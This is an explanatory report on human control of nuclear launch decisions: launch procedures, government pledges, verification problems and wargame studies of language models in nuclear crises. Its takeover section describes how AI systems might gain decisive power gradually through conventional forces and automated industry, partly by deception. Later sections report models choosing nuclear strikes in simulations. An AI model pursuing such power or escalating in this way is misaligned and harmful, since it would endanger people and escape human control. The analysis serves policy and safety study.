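# Human control of nuclear launch and AI takeover by conventional means

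## How a nuclear launch is ordered and what a gradual AI takeover means

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a government decides whether to use its nuclear weapons and carries out that decision. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and several of their governments have publicly stated that humans, not AI, will decide whether to use them. The best known of these human control pledges is the statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024. The pledges are meant to prevent nuclear delegation, the practice of giving an AI system the authority to order or carry out the use of nuclear weapons without a human decision.

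Other writers ask whether AI systems could take control of society from humans. In *The Terminator*, the computer Skynet does this by starting a nuclear war. Many researchers who worry about AI takeover have a slower process in mind, in which missiles play little or no part. Whether the pledges offer any protection against that depends on how a launch works and what a takeover would involve.

### The launch chain in the United States

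The launch chain is the series of steps from detecting an attack, through assessing it and deciding how to respond, to giving and carrying out the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, includes one estimate that about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the chain in the United States.

The chain begins with infrared satellites that watch for missile launches and ground radars that track missiles in flight. Software has long done much of this detection and tracking. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing process as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's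 Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss.

The next step is to assess whether an attack is under way. Computers collect and correlate the data and display the result. Officers then confirm the displays by voice with the crews at the sensor sites, according to *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. For an attack on North America, the final assessment combines the sensor data with the personal judgment of one officer, the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), about whether the data are valid. The procedure also uses two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one type of sensor should not be mistaken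 for an attack.

The assessment goes out on an emergency conference call to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On the call, military leaders describe the possible attack and advise the president on the options, many of which planners worked out years earlier. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a case, the "football", that reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. If there is time, the president can ask Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, to draw up a new option.

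Only the president can order a launch. Neither Congress nor the generals need to agree, and neither can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research Service explains in a companion paper on launch authority. Officers must obey only lawful orders, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to fire before the missiles landed would have less than 10 minutes to review the information and decide. The president can instead wait, since bombers can leave their bases early and missiles on submarines might survive an attack.

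To give the order, the president confirms his or her identity to officers at the Pentagon by reading out personal codes from a card known as the "biscuit". No step in the procedure tests whether the decision is wise. The order then goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command.

In the last step, execution, Strategic Command prepares the weapons that the chosen option requires, and crews launch them. E-6B aircraft can relay the order to submarines, bombers and missile centers, and can launch land-based missiles themselves if the control centers on the ground are disabled. In the defense authorization act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision.

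So a person must act at the assessment, decision, authentication and launch, while software already does much of the work before the assessment. It is less clear how much of that software is AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems or into its formal decision procedures, but he thought AI would almost certainly enter through neighboring systems. Half a year later, participants at a roundtable took it as given that AI was already in some components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because "AI" can mean an image classifier in a satellite ground station or a language model that briefs a general. Roundtable participants complained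 that people argue about AI as if it were one thing.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command center for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. It was a tense month; three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*). A computer at the center analyzed the satellite data for signs of a launch from American missile fields. According to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), this was meant to give Soviet leaders a few more minutes to decide whether to react. That night the computer indicated one missile launch, then four more.

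Petrov's job was to report any sign of an attack to his superiors. He reported a false alarm instead, and he was right. The satellite system had malfunctioned. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons. He thought the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, and five missiles were far too few. He also did not trust the satellites, and the ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

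Petrov had no authority to launch. He worked at the assessment step, where his actions determined what the people with authority were told. If he had passed the alarm on, humans would still have decided whether to launch, but within minutes and based on a report that missiles were coming. No one can know whether he saved the world, as popular accounts claim. Soviet leaders might also have doubted the warning, and the radar would soon have contradicted it.

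His main reason came from an idea about how a country would start a nuclear war, not from any sensor. Agahi doubts that AI systems have the political and military context to tell a launch from a genuine threat. A modern language model's training data certainly includes the idea that a first strike would involve more than five missiles. It is harder to say whether the model would give that idea more weight than a confident satellite reading when it had no second chance to decide.

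### Informing, recommending and making the decision

AI can inform a launch decision, for instance by filtering radar data or judging whether a heat signature looks like a missile. It can also recommend a decision, by ranking the president's options or advising whether to wait. Nuclear delegation refers only to a third role, in which AI makes the decision and no human needs to agree before launch.

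Most proposed uses of AI in nuclear forces fall well short of automated launch authority. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable sorted the possible uses into eight groups: research, monitoring, decision support, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. Automated launch authority is the most extreme form of force direction. Participants thought that even decision support, where a human still decides, could carry extreme risks, but they saw research as one of the safer uses.

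A well-known case near the far end is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union deployed during the Cold War. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the country's leaders, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer who operated it. Because a human still decided whether to launch, even Dead Hand stopped short of nuclear delegation as defined above.

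The hardest distinction to maintain is between recommending a decision and making one. A president might have eight minutes to respond, an AI-written assessment that an attack is under way, and a list of responses ranked by another AI system. The president would still formally make the decision, and every code and key would work as intended. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) questions what meaningful human control amounts to in such a case. Shanahan adds that people tend to trust machines too much, above all under stress and time pressure, and that leaders may not even know AI has shaped the information in front of them, because it may have entered through an ordinary intelligence report. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends an explicit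 ban on AI launch decisions, and either a ban or tight technical limits on AI advice about nuclear strategy.

### Gradual takeover and decisive power

All of this concerns a bad launch, but a takeover is a different kind of event. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys what experts expect from very advanced AI and finds a wide range of ideas about how humans might lose control. At one end, a single superintelligent system cooperates until it is strong enough, then suddenly seizes power. At the other, humans gradually cede control as AI systems replace them in the economy, politics and social life.

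From here on, "gradual takeover" means AI systems gaining control of society over months or years through many steps, most of them permitted by humans, rather than through one sudden strike. The steps could look ordinary. A defense ministry might let software run its supply depots, then its maintenance, then its drone fleets. A manufacturer might hand over one factory and, when output rises, the rest. Some steps could involve deception, and the process could still end quickly, with an AI system using force only once nobody could resist.

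The difference between a single strike and a gradual takeover matters particularly for nuclear weapons, because a strike happens on a certain day and the victims may be able to retaliate. An AI system planning a strike would have to seize the nuclear weapons that humans hold, disable them, or expect to survive their use. A gradual takeover may have no single day of attack. Early-warning satellites detect missiles, and they would not detect a step such as signing a contract to automate a drone factory.

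The AI systems would end up with decisive power, meaning enough military and economic advantage to impose their will on everyone else and keep that advantage. Researchers call this a "decisive strategic advantage" and usually have in mind a state or company that builds superintelligent AI first and keeps it under control, but the AI itself could also hold it. Amadori and colleagues list the means that experts have suggested, which include new weapons of mass destruction, drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and automated industry that multiplies production. Drones are part of a country's conventional forces, meaning all forces other than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and no existing nuclear pledge covers factories.

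Many experts doubt that any actor can gain decisive power. One of the three camps in the survey expects AI to take over a large share of human work without ever producing military technology that lets one actor overpower all the others.

### Deterrence, compellence and second-strike capability

Arguments about whether nuclear weapons could hold off a takeover use terms from coercion theory, the study of how threats work. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) explains the field for military readers.

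Deterrence is the use of a threat to stop someone from acting, so it has failed if a state has to carry out its threat. The Atlantic Council explains that the target must believe the threatening state has both the means and the will to follow through.

Compellence is the use of a threat to make someone act or give something up. Schwartz and Horowitz imagine Russia invading Estonia and threatening a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. The threat would be deterrence if Russia wanted to keep NATO from coming to Estonia's aid, and compellence if Russia wanted NATO's members to back down from their commitment to defend one another.

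Second-strike capability is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons that survived it, such as missiles on submarines at sea. It makes nuclear threats against a country that has it hard to believe, because carrying one out would bring devastating retaliation. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could undermine confidence in this capability. This could happen even if no AI system had any part in ordering a launch.

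### The question in three versions

If AI systems could gain decisive power through conventional forces, drones and factories, governments could honor every pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch and still lose control to AI.

An AI system able to fire nuclear missiles could kill enormous numbers of people, but it would also have to make the survivors obey in order to rule. It would need power stations and chip plants to keep running, and a nuclear war might destroy them.

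Humans who withhold launch authority from AI systems can threaten to use nuclear weapons to stop a takeover. That threat might delay a takeover by years, or not at all if no single step ever seemed bad enough to justify a nuclear war.

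## What governments have promised about AI and nuclear launch

Humans can threaten a launch only if they have kept the authority to order one. Several governments have promised that humans will keep this authority. The promises differ in which steps of the launch chain they cover, and most are a single sentence long.

### The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They signed no joint text, but each government published its own summary, or readout, of the talks. In the White House readout, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same sentence, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. Three and a half hours later,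 a ministry spokesperson published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed".

The choice of verb matters little. The two governments differed more over a second sentence, about developing military AI in a prudent and responsible way. Washington put it directly after the nuclear sentence, while Beijing included it only in the spokesperson's account, not in the main readout.

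The nuclear sentence does not mention AI; the connection comes from its position in a paragraph about AI. The sentence expresses a need, but neither president committed to any particular action to meet it or defined "control". Read literally, the sentence would allow AI in every step of the launch chain except the decision.

The same day, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before and called it a basic principle they could build on, according to the White House transcript. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was worried about the longer-term risk of two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI being unable to agree on almost anything in either field.

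Another reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to join a similar statement at a conference in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had a year earlier. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would act on it.

### What Washington, London and Paris had already promised

The United States had promised more than this two years earlier. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the document that sets out an administration's nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. That summer, the United States, Britain and France used nearly the same words in a joint working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement that allows five countries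 to have nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them.

The words "informing" and "executing" extend the promise to the steps before and after the decision. The NORAD commander's judgment of whether the sensor data are valid informs the president, and a missile crew executes the order when it turns its keys. How much the promise covers depends on the word "critical", and none of the three governments has published a list of critical actions. If software discards a radar track as false, the president never hears about it. One could call that step critical to informing the decision, or routine data processing of the kind computers have done for decades.

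Neither document binds a later president. The policy Congress adopted in the defense authorization act for 2025 is more durable because it is part of a statute, but it only states what AI "should not" compromise, and it focuses on execution. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but the Congress then sitting did not pass it.

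### The UN resolution of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, member states demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until those weapons are eliminated. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

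The resolution covers much more than the sentence from Lima, because a command, control and communications system includes the satellites, the computers that correlate their data, the conference call and the radio links to submarines. The preamble lists dangers that could arise long before anyone orders a launch, such as false outputs from an AI system and less time to respond. But the resolution does not define control or oversight. It invites governments to report on their safeguards voluntarily, and only as far as national security allows.

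The Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favor.

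*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) explains their reasons. Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. The three Western governments objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan wanted a resolution that also covered risks outside command systems. It also complained that the text did not account for how differently nuclear-armed states run these systems and how much they disclose about them.

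Four of these governments had already said that machines should not launch missiles, so the vote is not evidence that they want this. Washington objected partly to international regulation of AI in general. At the committee stage a month earlier, the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. Still, the vote helps show how far the pledges extend. When other countries asked for human control of the whole system, not only the launch decision, every government that owns such a system withheld its support.

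The resolution is not legally binding. Its main practical effect was to put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in 2026.

### Russia, Perimeter and the other nuclear-armed states

The resolution mentions statements by only four countries, China, the United States, France and Britain. None of the other five nuclear-armed states is known to have made an equally explicit pledge about AI. Russia's nuclear doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision on nuclear use for the president. India's 2003 doctrine allows only civilian political leaders to authorize retaliation. Taken literally, both rules exclude a decision by a machine, but they specify which people decide and do not mention AI. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily publish a rule for launching them. Pakistan has set out its concerns about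 AI at the UN but has not made such a pledge.

North Korea has come closest to declaring the opposite of human control over nuclear launch. A September 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces and requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. Either standing orders to human officers or a computer that orders the launch would satisfy that clause. Outsiders do not know which North Korea intends, or whether it has put either in place.

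Russia also inherited Perimeter, the semi-automatic Soviet launch system. Former Soviet officers and designers have described how it worked. The leadership would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors then looked for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether the General Staff was still in contact. If there were explosions and no contact, a small crew in a deep bunker received the authority to launch. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the missiles below.

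Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter without the crew and decided against it. Some people who worked on the system have argued that it made the world safer, because a leader who trusted it could wait out an uncertain warning, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

Perimeter is a good test of the pledges because an officer decides whether to fire, but the step just before that decision is automated. The officer's role means it would comply with the sentence from Lima. It would be harder to reconcile with the Western promise of 2022, because the officer's main evidence that the country is under attack and the officer's authority to respond would both come from an automatic process that no human had checked.

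### Statements in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. In May, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, counts both among the signs that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

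Talks between Washington and Beijing about AI went better. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to begin a dialogue, and met again at the White House in September. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares the two governments' summaries of the September meeting. China wrote that "AI must be kept under human control", which Lonergan considers an echo of the 2024 agreement. The United States announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons.

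The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). Launching a nuclear weapon is a major military action, so this would include the promise made in Lima and much more. But it is a minister's summary in a television interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

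By early December 2026, the Trump administration had not withdrawn the 2024 Lima sentence, but none of these statements repeated it. Perry World House judged in November that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons, but have not yet made formal commitments to renounce it. Sullivan had called the Lima sentence an agreement. Both descriptions are fair, because two leaders can agree on a principle without committing their governments to anything.

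The table sets out the main texts in order of date.

| State or body | Date | Wording | Legal force | Steps of the launch chain covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2003 | Civilian leaders authorize retaliation; no mention of AI | Government doctrine | Decision |
| United States, Britain, France | July 2022 | Human control and involvement for actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions | Joint political statement | Assessment, decision, execution; detection only if "critical" |
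| North Korea | September 2022 | Strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system | Domestic law | Decision in normal conditions; unclear after an attack |
| United States | October 2022 | Human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action | Executive policy, which a later president can replace | Same as the joint statement |
| United States and China | November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Separate readouts, no signed text | Decision |
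| Russia | November 2024 | The president decides on nuclear use; no mention of AI | Presidential decree | Decision |
| US Congress | December 2024 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution" | Statement of policy in a statute | Execution |
| UN General Assembly | December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over command, control and communications systems | Not binding; no nuclear-armed state in favor | All steps, without detail |
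| United States and China | November 2026 | AI not to be "autonomous for major military actions" | One minister's spoken account | Decision, by implication |
| Israel, Pakistan | None | No known pledge about AI | None | None |

### What the wording leaves out

The US–China sentence covers only the decision to launch, so it does not limit how AI shapes what a president knows before deciding. The 2022 Western wording partly closes this gap, but a person who only glances at a screen could count as "involved" in an assessment.

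In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission because they help it analyze vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, cites the remark in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander was describing analysis, and nothing in the quotation suggests that AI has a role in launch orders. Using AI for analysis in this way is compatible with every American pledge.

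The pledges also omit the choice of targets. A president picks from options that planners have prepared, and no pledge contains a rule about who or what prepares them. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball worries that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure menus of responses that lack more creative human solutions. Leaders may also trust such a menu too much, a tendency that researchers have tested in experiments. If the menu listed three kinds of nuclear strike and no option to wait, the president would keep full formal control of the decision but have very poor options to choose from.

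The pledges also don't mention conventional attacks on nuclear forces. An AI system could destroy an early-warning radar with a drone, or cut the link to a submarine with a cyberattack, without breaking the Lima sentence, because neither act involves a decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons might strike nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, and writes that India attacked such infrastructure during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding might cover such an attack, depending on what counts as major.

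This is the omission that matters most for a takeover. AI systems that controlled enough conventional weapons might be able to destroy submarines, silos and command posts, or block the messages between them. Humans would then be unable to carry out a launch, even though they alone still had the right to order one.

In September 2026, two scholars proposed rules for part of this problem in the Brookings Institution's *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons and on AI attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human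 control", so that the two countries could not use the phrase for different levels of automation.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The article also reports doubts about the hotline. Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the existing military line during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks Beijing may need days to decide how to respond in a crisis. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over in minutes. The two bans, if adopted, would not cover an AI-directed missile or drone attack on a submarine base.

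### Why nobody can check

A government that promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch cannot easily prove that it has done so. Older arms control treaties dealt with objects that satellites could photograph and inspectors could count. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, during which Russian and American officers could count the warheads on missiles. Software can't be checked this way, because a command center would look the same from outside whether its computers advised the officers or replaced them. A government could also switch from one arrangement to the other with a software update.

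Inspectors would need to see the software and the procedures around it. No nuclear-armed state is likely to allow that, because anyone who understood the system well enough to verify it would also know a lot about how to disrupt it. Mennesson and Harjani note that governments design these systems to be isolated and opaque, and have always been reluctant to disclose details. Secrecy makes it harder even for the system's owner to check that nobody has tampered with the AI.

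Perimeter shows that a state can keep a nuclear launch system secret for years. The Soviet Union had it in service by the mid-1980s, but the Western public learned of it only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The outside world would probably have found out no sooner if the designers had left out the human crew.

Even with full access, inspectors could confirm that an officer must turn a key, but not whether the officer would ever refuse. Jiang's shared definition would help, because two governments could currently inspect the same control room and disagree about whether it complied.

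Lonergan stresses that none of the recent US–China arrangements on AI includes verification or enforcement. She treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the chance of accidental war. By that standard, even without inspections, it would be useful for governments to publish their procedures or explain to each other which tasks they give to software. Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers in command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Much military AI has commercial origins, which Perry World House considers an advantage over older secret weapons programs because some of the standards for testing it are already public and an agreement could refer to them.

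Verification also matters less when cheating brings little benefit. Most leaders do not want to give away their most important power, and a country gains nothing obvious by letting a machine start a nuclear war. But a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders before they can respond would have a reason to break the pledge in secret. That fear led to the creation of Perimeter.

### The value of an easy promise

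Sullivan defended the pledge by arguing that rivals have to start somewhere, and that a proposition nobody opposes is a good place to start. Supporters do not claim that the pledge was hard to make. The United States and China have never negotiated a treaty limiting their nuclear weapons, but they said the same thing about AI and nuclear use on the same day, and other governments could then build on it. A year later, member states cited the Lima sentence in the UN resolution and called for more declarations like it.

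Perry World House also argues that concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation while traditional arms control has stalled, so agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than agreements on either subject alone. The center accepts that AI changes quickly but points out that armed forces adopt it slowly, so a rule made now could stay relevant for years.

If an official proposed an automated launch system, opponents in the military or the legislature could also cite the president's pledge. And each country has less reason to automate out of fear if it believes the other has not done so. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has documented a case in which the Lima sentence stopped a project.

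Sceptics also start from the fact that the promise was easy, since governments ruled out something they had no plans to do. Sullivan saw no imminent risk of it, and Shanahan, writing in 2025, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended it. The pledge therefore cannot be credited with the absence of AI launch authority today. It also does not prevent governments from integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute regards the Lima sentence as an important point of agreement, but she sees signs that both countries are doing this.

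Kimball takes a middle position, calling the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient because there are no agreed definitions, no rules and no means of holding anyone to account. He wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal and ideally binding commitment. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would rather limit US–China talks on AI to a modest exchange of technical practices than attempt an arms-control deal. The lack of any way to verify a deal favors their approach, but an exchange of practices would leave each government free to change its mind.

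The disagreement is largely about what happens next, since the case for an easy first step depends on a second one. Two years after Lima, the two governments have broadened their talks on AI and made a vaguer promise about military decisions. They have not defined human control or extended the nuclear statement to any other part of the launch chain. The record so far fits the sceptics' account better, though two years that include a change of American president may be too short for a fair test.

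## Experiments on people and AI models in nuclear crises

No government is known to have given an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, so evidence about what such a system would do comes from simulations. Most of these use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which read a description of a crisis and choose the next move. Other experiments test whether people defer to a machine's advice and whether they give in to a threat that a machine would carry out.

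### Language models as national leaders

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early study in 2024, a wargame in which language models governed invented nations. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some fell into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a wargame about a US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered their choices.

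*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. The action did not have to match the announcement.

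In 95% of the games, at least one side launched a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a limited attack on a military target. Claude launched one in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Nuclear threats against cities occurred in 76% of games, and all-out nuclear war occurred three times. Eight of the 30 available actions conceded something to the enemy, but no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

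In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. When the scenario had a deadline, it used them in every game and won three quarters of its matches. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, in which human raters reward cautious answers, gave the model a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override. He had no access to the training details and cannot prove this. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, such as a race for minerals or a plot to overthrow the government, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference.

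### Why so many games went nuclear

In some scenarios, the prompt came close to an instruction to launch. In one, intelligence reports warned of an imminent nuclear attack, and the prompt stated that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Two of the three all-out wars happened in that scenario. The third happened in one where defeat would end the country's independence and the prompt stated that "all options must be considered".

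The scoring also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that had taken the more extreme action gained territory. Threats against cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Players could see the results of earlier turns, so a model could learn that it lost territory when it acted more cautiously than its opponent.

Payne also added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level both times, and once described its strikes as strictly limited to military targets. The post also notes that even the most aggressive model chose a tactical strike or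 worse in at most 11% of its actions. The 95% figure is higher because it counts games, and a single strike is enough for a game to be counted.

These criticisms are strong against the findings on all-out war, which only Gemini chose deliberately, and only once. They are weaker against the findings on tactical nuclear use, because models often chose it themselves and argued for it at length, usually as a way to show resolve while leaving room for a settlement.

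League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, came across another possible cause by accident. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, both played by AI. The players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, and avoided it again when the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when the analysts ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version, and their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the menu, so they do not know which difference mattered. They estimate that a few hundred runs with one model could answer the question.

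*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points to the training texts to explain how models behave in simulated nuclear crises. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while little has been written on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and their private doubts rarely become training data. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how human leaders would act. This is a fair objection to using the games to study human wars, but it matters less for delegating nuclear decisions to a model, because a government considering that would need to know how the model behaves.

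### One model in three experiments

Two later studies tested GPT-5.2 in different settings. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models a far simpler choice. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest against a country without any. A launch would win immediately, with no possible retaliation. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians. In English, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs of every scenario, including one where its side was far enough ahead to win without launching. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing and in none when it was level or ahead.

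Jensen and colleagues built the largest test so far. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The team varied the country and the wording and gave each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers and to threaten it in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

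| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One decision, no possible retaliation, prompt in English | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a game offers many chances to launch and a question offers only one. But the gap is too large for that difference alone to explain. The same model launched almost always or almost never, depending on what the researchers told it about winning, time and retaliation.

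The language of the prompt also affected launch rates. In an evenly balanced contest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when Touchent wrote the prompt in English and in 17% when he wrote it in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often included the moral consequences of a launch, which were not in the prompt. But five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

Role-play is a problem for all of this work. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. The game format removes these refusals, which are also a kind of behavior. A model told that it is playing a game has no reason to treat the deaths as real. But a military that wanted a model's advice would probably also find wording that the model accepted. A real nuclear crisis would also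 create the conditions under which GPT-5.2 became most dangerous, including a deadline of minutes and a threat to the country's survival.

For a government considering nuclear delegation, the models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem than their average answers. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The share of nuclear answers also varied by country, averaging 31% across all models when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different doctrines. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether experts would have been more consistent.

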